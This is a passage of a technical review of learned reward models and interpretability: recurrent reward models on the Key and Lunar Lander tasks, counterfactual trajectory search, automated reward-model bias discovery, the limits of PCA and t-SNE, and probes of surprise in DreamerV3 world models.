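Another possible explanation is that an LSTM settles at some resting point when it receives nearly the same input for 90 steps, and that training on random agents that keep moving does little to determine which region that point is in. The correlation in the data might then have affected the direction of the memory's drift without causing the drift. A fourth class that required only a visit without the key would fill up with visits of a few steps, which the data already contained. It would need a minimum, such as 30 treasure steps without the key, and probably an agent that moves less.

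Experiments with real robots have since tested the general remedy of adding the missing failures to the training data. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) started from Robometer, a reward model that predicts how much of a task a robot has completed, and noted that large robot datasets consist mostly of successes. In a failed pouring attempt that a person had scored at 0.4, the motion of the cup alone raised the model's prediction to 0.77. On a cup-stacking task, the model predicted about 0.5 before any cup had moved. After a robot trained with the model's rewards, its success rate fell from 45% to 5%.

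Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then fine-tuned Robometer on data that included failures from one of four sources. Over three tasks, the average success rate was 40% with the original model's rewards and between 60% and 73% with the adapted models' rewards. In every case, the reward also included a person's judgment of whether the attempt succeeded. The highest average came from staged failures, in which an operator guided the robot's arm by hand, with only five trajectories per task. With 20 trials per task, the ranking of the four sources is uncertain, but all four improved on the original. The results support adding failures to the data, but they don't establish why the Key model drifted, because Robometer is a different kind of network.

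### Scripts that would separate the possible causes

The published script can't show why the model rewards an agent without the key, because three things increase together as the agent waits: its time at the treasure, its time at one particular spot, and the time since the episode began. Elapsed time is a plausible cause. An agent never loses the key, so the share of random agents that have it can only rise during an episode, which makes a late step weak evidence of having the key. However, a plot of the model's predicted reward over time shows reward only after the agent picks up the key, which counts against this explanation.

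The scripts below are a proposal. In all of them, the agent avoids the key zone, so the correct reward is always 0. The entries give the model's expected output at the end of the script under each explanation.

| Script | Time at the treasure | Time at one spot | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the published spot until step 100 | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Wait in another corner of the treasure zone until step 100 | Reward | No reward | Reward |
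| Wait far from the treasure until step 95, then enter it for 5 steps | No reward | No reward | Reward |

Splitting the wait into many short visits would also show whether the stay has to be continuous. The causes may combine. If they do, the step at which the undeserved reward begins would be more informative than whether it appears. Early and colleagues released their trained models, so running these scripts on all ten would require no new training and would show whether the failure is typical of the design or specific to the model they plotted.

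Retraining would test the explanation based on the data. One set of models could learn from short visits only, with equal numbers of treasure steps with and without the key, which would remove the correlation without adding long waits. Another set could learn from data that include long waits without the key. If the balanced short visits stopped the drift, the correlation was probably the cause. If only the long waits stopped it, a lack of practice at keeping a memory unchanged would be the better explanation. Each model on this task took at most two hours to train.

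### Searching for failures that nobody has scripted

A hand-written script can only reveal a failure that its author has thought of. In a task with one key and one treasure, a long wait without the key is easy to think of, but a robot in a kitchen could fail in ways that no one would anticipate.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses a search to generate trajectories instead of having a person script them. The search takes a trajectory from a trained agent, picks a state in it and generates a different continuation from that state. The user sees both continuations with the average reward that the learned reward function gives each. For example, if a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user can guess that the function penalises swerving.

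A weighted sum of six criteria determines which pair the search selects:

- *Validity*: the two continuations receive very different average rewards.
- *Proximity*: their positions, actions and surroundings are similar.
- *Diversity*: the pair differs from earlier pairs in its length, its starting time and which continuation scores higher.
- *State importance*: the pair starts where the agent strongly favours some actions over others. (The printed formula is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when the agent has no favourite, so it appears to have the wrong sign.)
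- *Realisticness*: the new continuation scores higher than the original, as a rough sign that an agent trained on the function might produce it.
- *Sparsity*: both continuations are short.

Wehner and colleagues compared two algorithms against random generation. *Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization* adapts the tree search used in game-playing programs. It tries sequences of actions, completes them at random, scores the resulting pairs and concentrates on the more promising branches. The simpler *Deviate and Continue* departs from the original trajectory three times, then follows the agent's own policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. Both algorithms start from every state of the original trajectory in turn and keep the best pair.

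The test used a small grid representing a burning building, where an agent earns a reward of 10 for each of seven people it rescues and 1 for each step it uses a fire extinguisher. The learned reward function was trained on 1,000 expert trajectories.

| | Monte Carlo search | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
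| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |

Wehner and colleagues tested how informative the pairs are by training a neural network, in place of human readers, on 800 of them. The network learned to predict the average reward from 46 hand-made features of each continuation. Pairs from the Monte Carlo search were the most informative, but even with these, the correlation between the predictions and the learned function's rewards on unseen pairs was at most 0.60, which left much of the function unexplained.

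With these settings, the search would probably have missed the Key failure. Its best pairs last about three steps, while the drift builds up over a long wait. Both algorithms also rely on the trained agent's policy. One discards actions that the agent is very unlikely to take, and the other uses the policy to sample its departures. If the agent has learned to fetch the key, they would rarely try a continuation that skips it. Dropping the preference for short pairs and allowing unlikely actions would help, but would make the search much larger.

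The method also uses only rewards. In the Key task, it could at best show that waiting without the key earns too much reward, and the user would still have to recognise that the reward was undeserved. The path of the hidden state also shows that the model represented the situation correctly when the agent arrived but later stopped doing so. The two methods would work well together, with the search proposing trajectories and the plots showing where the memory goes wrong.

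Earlier work on learned reward functions relied on a person to interpret a picture. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. In a grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal square, the map showed that the learned function depended mostly on the picture after the move. From this, they guessed that the function gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, and they tested the guess with hand-made pictures. The output was close to 1 with the goal removed and close to 0 with two goals, one of them covered by the agent, which confirmed the guess.

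Agents trained on the wrong reward function still performed well, even in a version of the grid with two goals. Michaud and colleagues concluded that such methods can show when a reward function's output will change but not whether the change will affect an agent's behaviour. A saliency map would also be poorly suited to the Key failure, because the error may build up from dozens of small updates, none of which stands out.

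Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplified reward functions before plotting them. They replaced r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action a, γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ assigns a number to each state. This change leaves the best behaviour the same, so they could choose the Φ that made the rewards as sparse or as smooth as possible. It worked well on simple rewards that they had deliberately complicated. In a grid, reward models that had learned from expert demonstrations or from comparisons stayed hard to read, probably because they contained real errors that no choice of Φ can remove. For a recurrent reward model, Φ would have to depend on the hidden state as well.

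Most recent automated searches have dealt with reward models that score text. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model itself to guide a search for responses that it scores too high or too low. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons for a model's preferences and filters them by editing the responses. It identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

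In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest features that a leading reward model might wrongly favour. Other language models then rewrote responses with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the average reward while a separate judge preferred the responses without it. The search kept the best candidates, varied them and tested them again. Ten of the 17 final candidates, including putting three spaces between words, passed a statistical test on new data.

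This search has a weakness similar to the gap in the Key data. Its first suggestions come from sampled responses, and Wang and colleagues found that the language model was less likely to suggest a feature that was rare in the sample. Repeatedly varying the suggestions can partly make up for this. For example, the search found the triple spaces, a failure that was not in the original sample, by starting from a single response with a typing error. It moved from typing errors to doubled words, which the reward model scored lower, and then to extra spaces, which the reward model scored higher.

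The Key task is small enough that an investigator could try every case instead of relying on clever suggestions. A script could divide the 100 steps into ten blocks of ten, with the agent spending each block at the key, at the treasure or somewhere else. If we ignore the few steps of travel, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such scripts, few enough to run all of them through a network with a two-number memory. In 1,024 of them the agent never goes to the key, and these include the long wait that the model fails. The oracle can supply the correct return for every script, so the investigator could find the worst failures by sorting the scripts by the error in the model's predicted return. With six places instead of three, there would be about 60 million scripts. Without an oracle, the investigator could only sort by predicted return and ask people to judge the scripts at the top of the list.

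## A Lunar Lander reward model that departs from its specification

The Key model rewarded an agent for waiting at the treasure without the key, which was clearly an error. In the fifth task, a modified Lunar Lander game, Early and colleagues trained a model that also gave rewards that weren't in the specification. But agents trained with models of the same design did better than agents trained on the specification, and they suggest that the differences "could actually be seen as *improvements*".

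### Land, wait, take off, hover

The agent flies a spacecraft with a main engine and a side engine. Early and colleagues kept the game's physics but replaced its scoring. The lander must land on a pad, stay there for 50 steps, then take off and hover in a zone above the pad until step 500. An episode ends early if the craft leaves the side of the screen.

Eight numbers describe the craft at each step: its horizontal and vertical position, two velocities, its tilt, its rate of rotation and a contact sensor for each leg. None of them records how long it has been on the pad. The true task state is therefore a counter h, which starts at 0:

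h(t+1) = min(h(t) + 1, 50) on the pad, and h(t+1) = h(t) anywhere else

The counter determines which of two reward rules applies. It doesn't reset when the lander leaves the pad, so two visits of 25 steps add as much to it as one visit of 50.

- *Below 50*, each step on the pad with both legs down earns 1.
- *At 50*, each step with neither leg touching the ground earns 1, and each step in the hover zone earns another 1. The zone spans heights from 0.75 to 1.25.

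Both rules add a small guiding reward,

0.1 × max(2 − (distance + speed + |tilt| + |rotation rate|), 0)

where the distance is measured to the pad under the first rule and to a point at height 1, the middle of the hover zone, under the second. This term is never more than 0.2. A motionless, upright lander in the middle of the zone earns 2.2 per step, while the pad can earn no more than 49 in total, because the fiftieth step there already falls under the second rule.

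### Four flights

The recurrent models again had a hidden state of two numbers and learned from the returns of whole trajectories. On the map for the best skip-connection model, hidden states where the lander has spent fewer than 50 steps on the pad lie to the right and the others to the left, with few points between them. Hovering states form a separate region. Early and colleagues ran four scripted trajectories through this model. They had divided all returns by 100 for training, but the table uses the original scale.

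| Script | Return | Should cross from right to left | Should enter the hovering region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 660 | Yes | Yes |
| No Hover | 220 | Yes | No |
| Too Short | 20 | No | No |
| Never Landed | 0 | No | No |

The hidden state behaved as it should in all four cases. In Correct, it crossed once the lander had been on the pad for long enough, then moved into the hovering region. In No Hover, it made the same crossing and went no further. Early and colleagues describe this lander as staying on the pad for too long, but it must also have flown, because a lander that never took off could earn at most 149 (49 from the pad and 0.2 for each of 500 steps). To earn its return, it must have spent at least 66 steps in the air.

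Too Short is the most informative of the four. The lander touches down on the pad, slips off it and rests on other ground until the episode ends. The model's memory didn't cross to the left during that long rest, as it would have if it only counted steps since the start or since touchdown. It therefore passed a test much like the long wait that the Key model failed.

The script doesn't show whether the hidden state also kept the partial count. A lander that spent 25 steps on the pad, rested elsewhere for 100 and then returned would test this. If the state kept the count, the crossing should come 25 steps after the return. It is also unclear how far these flights were scripted. Early and colleagues describe their probe trajectories as hand-specified, but an accidental slip looks more like something picked from a recording. If the recordings came from the training data, this test was easier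 than the one using the Key scripts.

### Half of the models

Early and colleagues trained ten models of each design and based their evaluation on the best five. The first versions predicted many negative rewards, although no reward in this task is negative. Changing the output layer to discourage negative predictions immediately helped every design with a memory. Some models still stalled at a squared return error of about 2.1 on the reduced scale, while others got below that level and then improved rapidly. Most of the discarded models had stalled there.

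The memoryless network never passed it either, and finished at 2.297. The stuck models predicted returns about as well as a network that can't count, so they had probably failed to learn the counter. Early and colleagues instead stress the negative predictions, which were more common in the stuck models, and argue that other steps then need inflated rewards to bring the total back up. Both explanations could be true, since a model without a counter has to fit the totals some other way. They propose several remedies, including an output that can't go below zero and a penalty on widely varying rewards, but did not test them.

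Someone working with human labels could still spot the stuck models, because the return error can be computed from the labels alone. But Early and colleagues ranked the rest by the error in the reward for each step, which requires an oracle.

The table shows the typical errors of the best five models and the hovering by agents trained on each design. The errors were converted from the published mean squared errors to the original scale.

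| Model | Typical error in the return | Typical error in a step's reward | Agent's return from hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN | 152 | 0.87 | No agents trained |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 64 | 3.47 | Almost none |
| Instance Space LSTM | 111 | 0.97 | Almost none |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | 71 | 0.86 | About 200 at its peak |

A typical error of 0.86 is large when the reward never exceeds 2.2, and it is almost the same as the error of the network without memory. The plots show the best of the five models of this design, whose error will have been somewhat lower. Even so, the design's step rewards only roughly approximate the oracle's, and nobody would have expected such a gap in hovering from either error column.

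### What the reward map shows

Early and colleagues plotted the best model's predicted reward across the screen for different amounts of time on the pad. The model broadly follows the oracle, rewarding the pad before the fiftieth step on it and the hover zone afterwards, but they point out three departures.

The departure they discuss most is that the upper half of the hover zone receives more reward than the lower half. The specification doesn't favour the upper half, since the guiding reward peaks at height 1 and falls off equally above and below. Speed and tilt also affect the guiding reward, so if the map reflects faster or more tilted flight in the lower half, some difference would be correct, but at most 0.2.

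The reward model also has a "funnel" of intermediate reward between the pad and the hover zone, which may guide the agent upwards. Only the funnel's shape can depart from the specification, since the oracle already gives a reward of at least 1 for every airborne step once the counter reaches 50.

The last is a small negative reward near the edges of the screen. It may discourage an agent from flying off and ending the episode. But Early and colleagues tried to suppress negative rewards during training, as a symptom of models that had failed to learn. Counting them as an improvement here would therefore require some evidence about how they affect agents.

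### Better agents than the oracle's

The agents trained for 800 episodes with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Agents trained on any of the three recurrent designs learned to collect the full 49 points from the pad, but only those trained on the skip-connection model reliably learned to hover. Their hovering return was about 200, or about 200 steps in the zone at 1 point per step. These agents also outperformed agents trained on the oracle reward on every component of the score, by the widest margin on hovering.

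Other researchers have seen learned rewards beat true ones. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that simulated robots did slightly better with a reward model trained on 1,400 comparisons than with the true reward. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar advantage in some domains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one in language models and offers the explanation that an agent learns slowly when the reward hardly differs between the actions it is currently likely to take, however accurate that reward is. In the paper's main experiment, the imperfect reward models gave a language model's likely answers more widely spread scores than the true reward did, and the language model improved faster in the first couple of passes through the data. With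 longer training, the true reward of the answers levelled off sooner under the imperfect models, and sometimes fell.

The lander's advantage may also be that its agents learn faster. Training both groups for several thousand episodes would show whether the oracle's agents catch up.

The groups also differed in what their agents observed. Agents in the oracle group observed the true counter, while the others observed the LSTM's hidden state, which may be easier to use, as on the Timer task. Training some agents with the oracle's rewards and the LSTM's hidden state, and others with the learned rewards and the true counter, would show how much the rewards and the observations each contribute.

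### Safety from falling, or a habit in the data

Early and colleagues attribute the preference for the upper half to gravity. An agent that acts partly at random will sometimes sink, and it is less likely to drop out of the zone if it hovers well above the bottom edge. This is a plausible reason why the preference might help, but they ran no experiment to isolate the effect. It also doesn't explain how the model learned the preference, since its only labels were returns from an oracle that rewards both halves equally.

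Another hypothesis is that the map reflects where the agents that produced the training data happened to fly. Random flying would hardly ever produce a landing followed by a hover, so Early and colleagues reused 12,000 episodes from agents that were learning from the oracle reward. They limited each class of outcome to a fifth of the data, which left 9,762 trajectories.

Suppose the pilots in the data spent three steps in the upper half of the zone for every step in the lower half. A model that assigns a reward of 2.2 everywhere predicts a total of 8.8 for four such steps. A model that assigns 2.6 in the upper half and 1.0 in the lower half also predicts 8.8, so the labels fit both models equally well. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gives a related explanation for its own result: reward learning favours behaviour "typically followed by high reward". If the better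 pilots hovered high and the worse ones only passed through the lower half, height would be associated with good flights, and the model could reward height itself.

Both hypotheses may be true. The oracle's agents may have learned to fly high because it was safer, and the reward model may then have learned this habit from them. In that case, the new agents benefited from the experience of earlier ones. The 12,000 episodes are fifteen times what a single agent gets, so it would be less surprising that the learned reward produced better agents.

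The easiest check is to count how often the landers in the released dataset hovered at each height and see how this relates to their returns. If the data don't favor the upper half, the data hypothesis becomes less plausible. If they do, retraining on flights that hover equally often and equally long in both halves should remove the preference for the upper half from the map.

One could test whether height helps by changing only the reward. One group of agents could train on the learned reward as it is, a second on a version that averages the reward at each point in the zone with the reward at its mirror image about height 1, and a third on a version that swaps the zone's upper and lower halves. If gravity explains the advantage over the oracle, the first group should hover longest and the third should fall through the bottom of the zone most often. If all three hover equally well, the advantage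 came from something else.

### When a departure is an error

A reward model can differ from its specification and still lead to the same best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences each kind of training data cannot rule out and which differences do not matter for a given use. If the reward depends on the current step, the exact returns for every possible trajectory determine it except for its values on steps that can never occur and changes by *potential shaping*, which Jenner and Gleave used to simplify reward functions without altering the best behaviour.

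A standing preference for the upper half would reward a lander at every step it stayed there. Potential shaping adds nothing while a lander stays still, because the added terms cancel when episodes are scored by a plain sum, as here. A recurrent model could offset the preference with lower rewards at other times, and the map doesn't rule this out. To test for it, a matched pair of scripts could have one lander hover at height 0.85 and the other at 1.15 for the same 200 steps, after flights with equal oracle returns. Any gap between the predicted returns would be an error in how the model values the two flights, and not merely in how it spreads the reward over time.

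Even such an error would reduce the agent's reward only slightly here. An agent that followed the preference to the top of the zone would be 0.25 from the target point and would lose 0.025 per step in guiding reward, or 5 points in 200 steps that earn up to 440. The Key model's error could lead an agent to skip the task, whereas this one would lead it to favor one way of doing the task over others that the oracle rewards almost equally. If Early and colleagues are right about gravity, the favored way is also safer.

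That conclusion applies only to this environment. Skalse and colleagues note that different ambiguities may be tolerable when a reward is used in a different environment. In a steady updraught, the top of the hover zone would be the dangerous edge, and the same preference would lead the lander towards it.

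## Signs of repeated prediction error in a DreamerV3 world model

Early and colleagues could plot their reward models' hidden states directly because each state had only two numbers. World models usually have much larger hidden states. DreamerV3 is a general-purpose agent that learns a world model and then trains on trajectories the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that its recurrent state has 1,024 numbers in the smallest published version and 8,192 in the default one. An investigator has to reduce such a state to two or three numbers before plotting it.

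### Drawing a state with hundreds of numbers

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, treats each recorded hidden state as a point in a space with one axis per number. It subtracts the average point and finds the direction along which the points vary most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. For a plot, the investigator keeps two components, u₁ and u₂, and computes

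x = u₁ · (h − average) and y = u₂ · (h − average)

*Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) points out that the same components also minimise the average error from moving each point to its nearest position on the flat map. The map stays fixed, so a scripted path can be plotted on a map made from ordinary trajectories.

PCA can miss important features because it ranks directions by how much the hidden state moves along them, regardless of what the movement represents. Suppose changes in an agent's position move the hidden state back and forth by 10 units along each of two directions, while picking up a key moves it by 1 unit along a third. A two-component plot will show the position but not the key, even if the reward depends only on the key.

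In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify two features of the same input, one easy and one hard. It classified both perfectly on new data. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the output used both in the same way. A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. Features that were more common in the training data also accounted for more of the variance, which is a problem for scripted trajectories because they often contain events that are rare in training.

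PCA plots can still suggest what to measure. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) plotted latent states from world models of the same family as DreamerV3, with arrows showing the average movement in each part of the plot. A latent rollout that began in an unfamiliar state soon joined the main flow of arrows. Berger and colleagues call these plots observations, not definitive findings. They then decoded body positions from the rollouts and compared them with a simulator. The errors kept growing while a standard measure of unfamiliarity fell back to its normal level.

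Another method, *t-SNE*, arranges the points on a plane so that each keeps roughly the same neighbours. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) used it on DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor. The agent moved between two patches of food that ran down as it ate. Fonseca and colleagues plotted 20,000 imagined states and coloured each by its value, the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. The states formed separate groups, with high values where the patch was rich and low values where the other patch was out of view. They take this as evidence that the agent represents distance and scarcity.

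The plot leaves out the recurrent state, so it can't directly show what the model remembers. Each point represents the 1,024 numbers of the model's random latent variable, which describes the current moment. The colours also don't distinguish between situations that are worth the same to the agent, such as a rich patch late in an episode and a poorer one early on.

The gaps between groups are unreliable too. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE plots unchanged. If the squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, adding 100 makes them 101 and 104, and the plot can still show the same well-separated groups. They also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as far away from all the others, so a script that drives a network into a strange state might produce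 a point that appears in an ordinary group. And because t-SNE positions all points together, adding a scripted path means redrawing the plot.

A simpler summary reduces the state to a single distance. In *HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025), a small network navigates a maze whose doors open and close, and updates its state several times before each move. After each update, Dang and Rawlinson measured how far the state was from its final value. The distance was smaller when the network kept its state from the previous move than when it started afresh. When the network kept its state, the distance was larger if a door had just opened or closed. Both results fit the paper's hypothesis that the state contains a planned path.

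But a distance doesn't show what changed, and the curve ends at zero whether or not the final plan is good. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the architecture behind this agent can settle on a false solution and stay there. Dang and Rawlinson also combined doors on the agent's route with doors elsewhere, which they say dilutes the effect. Comparing a script that closes a door on the shortest path with one that closes an irrelevant door would test the hypothesis more directly.

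A probe avoids some of these problems because it is trained to find the direction that best predicts a chosen quantity, even if the state moves little along that direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that PCA generally performs worse than simple methods that use labels.

### Recurrent state, latent variable and surprise

DreamerV3 carries a recurrent state h and a random latent variable z from one step to the next. A GRU updates h, while z is a list of discrete variables, each with a fixed number of possible values.

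1. The GRU computes h(t) from h(t−1), z(t−1) and the last action.
2. The dynamics predictor uses h(t) alone to assign probabilities, p, to the possible values of z(t).
3. The encoder uses h(t) and the new observation to assign revised probabilities, q, and the model draws z(t) from them.
4. Other networks use h(t) and z(t) to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue.

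In a latent rollout there is no new observation, so the model draws z(t) from p instead of q.

The difference between p and q measures how much the observation changed the model's expectations. DreamerV3 measures it with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL = Σ q ln(q / p)

The KL for each choice is a sum over its values, and the total KL is the sum over all the choices. Suppose a choice has two values and the predictor gives each a probability of 0.5. If the observation changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL is 0.37. If the predictor had instead given them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the KL would be 1.76. Training pushes the KL down, except where it is already below 1. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used the same quantity to measure surprise and found that it rose as they added more noise to observations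 in driving and robot simulators.

The GRU computes h(t) before the model receives the observation at step t, so anything in h(t) that relates to the surprise at that step must be a forecast based on earlier steps.

### A trained probe that resembles a count of surprises

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) asked whether h also records how badly the model has been predicting lately. The paper uses "confusion" to mean a run of surprising steps, rather than a single surprise or an unfamiliar input. Aadithiyan trained small DreamerV3 world models on three simulated control tasks: CartPole, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright; Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target; and Pendulum. Each model had 256 numbers in h, a quarter of the smallest size that Hafner and colleagues list, although the paper describes this as the smallest DreamerV3 configuration.

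The recorded hidden states came from agents that chose actions at random, so this was not trajectory probing. Aadithiyan trained a probe to predict from h(t) whether the KL at step t was above its median. The probe scored 0.86 on CartPole, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen high-KL state above a randomly chosen low-KL one 86% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

Aadithiyan then looked for a simple formula that would reproduce the trained probe's output, and found that a discounted count of recent surprises came close:

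C(t) = s(t) + 0.95 s(t−1) + 0.95² s(t−2) + …

Here s is 1 on steps with above-median KL and 0 on all others. Ten surprising steps in a row raise the count from zero to 8.0, and ten calm steps then lower it to 4.8. A surprise loses half its weight in about 13 steps. On CartPole, the count explained 80% of the variation in the trained probe's output, with almost the same figure for all five independently trained models. The current step's KL explained only 52%, so the probe's output depends on more than the latest surprise.

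The network may be predicting the next surprise rather than counting past ones. The paper argues that nothing in training requires h to represent uncertainty, but training the dynamics predictor does encourage it. Training penalises the predictor for being too confident when the next observation is hard to foresee, so it has to spread its probabilities. Its only input is h, so h must contain information about how predictable the next observation is. If surprises tend to come in runs, a good forecast of the next surprise will look very much like a count of recent ones.

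### The matched test and the other two tasks

A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models separately and measure how much they disagree. This *ensemble* method works well for unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary CartPole states, an ensemble of five models predicted high surprise as well as the trained probe, with a score of 0.87. Aadithiyan therefore designed a test to distinguish the probe from the ensemble.

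The test used 10,000 ordinary states and the same states with observations corrupted by noise. Aadithiyan sorted them all into ten bins by KL, then put the 30% of each bin with the lowest reconstruction error in one group and the 30% with the highest in another. The two groups had almost the same average KL (22.9 and 23.9), but their average reconstruction errors differed by a factor of nine. The trained probe scored 0.72 at separating the groups, and the ensemble scored 0.55. (This is slightly above chance, although the ensemble was below chance according to the paper's abstract.) At detecting unfamiliar inputs, the ensemble scored 0.97 and the trained probe 0.49.

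The trained probe and the ensemble clearly respond to different things on CartPole. However, the matched test sorts states by the reconstruction error of the current step, not by the number of recent surprising steps. On CartPole, reconstruction error correlates more strongly with the speed of the pole's rotation (0.50) than with that number (0.40). Some of the trained probe's success may therefore come from the pole's motion, which any good model of the task has to represent.

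The table compares the three tasks. The last two columns come from a test in which an agent relying on latent rollouts could request a real observation on 30% of steps and had to catch as many of the most surprising quarter of steps as possible. Random requests would catch about 30% of these steps. All figures are averages over several training runs, except that the paper gives no such average for the first column on Reacher and Pendulum.

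| Task | Trained probe's output explained by the count | Matched test | Surprises caught using the trained probe | Surprises caught using the previous step's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 80% | 0.72 | 63% | 63% |
| Reacher | 26% | 0.65 | 54% | 27% |
| Pendulum | 86% | 0.40 | 73% | 76% |

On Pendulum, the matched test gave the opposite of the expected result, even though the count fits best there. Aadithiyan attributes this to how reconstruction error correlates with the count among states with similar KL. The correlation is positive on CartPole (0.39) but negative on Pendulum (−0.12), so the "high error" group on Pendulum tends to have had slightly fewer recent surprises. This explanation doesn't fit Reacher, where the correlation is also negative (−0.09) but the score is above 0.5. Sorting the Pendulum states by the count itself raised the score only to 0.53, because the current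 KL already accounts for most of the count.

On Reacher, the previous step's KL was no better than chance at finding the next surprise, yet the trained probe found twice as many surprises. The count explains only a quarter of the probe's output, so the probe must have used something else in h, perhaps the arm's position or speed, to forecast which steps would be hard to predict. On CartPole and Pendulum, where a single previous KL value did about as well as the trained probe, the probe's output may also be a forecast that happens to resemble a count.

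Scripted trajectories on CartPole could test whether h keeps a record of past surprises or contains only a forecast. Two scripts would end with the same 30 steps of actions and clean observations, but noise would corrupt the ten preceding observations in one of them. CartPole's observations include both positions and velocities, so a few clean steps should be enough for the model to recover the physical state. If h keeps a record, the trained probe's output should stay higher after the noise, with the gap between the scripts halving roughly every 13 steps. The gap should close almost at once if h contains only a forecast.

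### A direction far from the top components

The output of a trained probe of this kind rises as the hidden state h moves along a direction v. Aadithiyan compared v with the top 50 principal components of h on CartPole and reports an angle of 88.2° between v and the closest direction that those components can form together. At 90°, the components would contain none of v. A movement of length 1 along v would shift a point by at most 0.03 in any plot of those components, so it would not be visible. The angles for Reacher and Pendulum are similar.

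On average, 50 of 256 components contain 50/256, or about 20%, of a random direction's squared length, which corresponds to an angle of about 64°. By the paper's definition, v is therefore much further from the top components than a random direction typically is.

The paper also states that 9% of v lies within the top 50 components, which doesn't match the angle. An angle of 88.2° would put only cos²(88.2°), or 0.1%, of v there, while 9% would mean an angle of about 72.5°. An appendix puts about 0.5% of v in the top ten components alone, which is more than the angle implies for all 50. One possible explanation is that 88° is a typical angle between v and each individual component. That would nearly fit the 9%, but a random direction would then be at about 87°, so the angle would no longer be remarkable. Depending on which figure is right, the top 50 components contain either almost none of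 v or about half the share expected by chance.

Even with the larger angle, the top components could still contain information about surprise. A linear probe has to give a large weight to a component that varies little in order to use it, and this tilts the probe's direction towards such components. Suppose the hidden state has two components with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and surprising states differ from calm ones by one standard deviation on each. The best linear probe gives the components weights of 0.1 and 1, so its direction is 84° from the first component, even though a plot of either component would separate the states equally well.

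Aadithiyan tested two other explanations for the angle. Forcing the GRU's gate to fixed values between 0.5 and 0.99 changed the angle by only 1.3°, so an extreme gate setting is not the cause. Aadithiyan also split h into four blocks of units and found that each block alone predicted high surprise with a score between 0.87 and 0.90. The information is spread widely across h, which makes it more likely that the top components contain some of it. Training a new probe on the top 50 components alone would show whether they do. If its score stayed high, plots of those components could show surprise, and the paper's description of the signal as "invisible to any variance-based method" would be wrong.

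### Removing the direction

Aadithiyan also claims that the model uses the signal. To test this, the paper removes the part of the hidden state that lies along v,

h′ = h − (h · v) v

where v has length 1, and compares the result with 50 edits along random directions. On CartPole, removing v changed the trained probe's output by −0.586, while the random edits changed it by 0.001 on average.

This result was guaranteed because the trained probe computes its output from h · v. Removing that part of h makes the probe give the same output for every state. Removing a random direction barely changes the output, because a random direction in 256 dimensions hardly overlaps with v. A second kind of edit replaced h · v with the value from another real state and changed the output by −0.761. This edit keeps the hidden state more realistic, but it still changes the only quantity the probe uses.

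Comparisons with random edits are more informative when the investigator's choice of direction doesn't determine the result in advance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in one case, removing the 50 top-ranked features of a model's internal state had no more effect than removing 50 random ones. In Aadithiyan's experiment, the choice of direction left only the results at later steps and the model's behaviour undetermined.

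The later steps do provide good evidence that h carries a slowly fading quantity along v, although they don't show that anything other than the trained probe responds to it. After one step, 81% of the initial effect on the trained probe's output remained, compared with 60% after five steps and 50% after ten. The network could have restored the missing part from its next inputs, but it did so only gradually. Between the first step and the tenth, the effect shrank by about 5% per step, which matches the 0.95 in the count. The effect also stood out from random edits in all five CartPole models.

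The evidence from behaviour is weaker. Removing v reversed the decision to request a real observation in 82% of cases, compared with 25% for random edits, and the effect was clear in three of the five models. But Aadithiyan added this decision rule to the agent, and it applies a threshold to the trained probe's output. Removing v can change that output and reverse the decision even if the world model makes no use of v.

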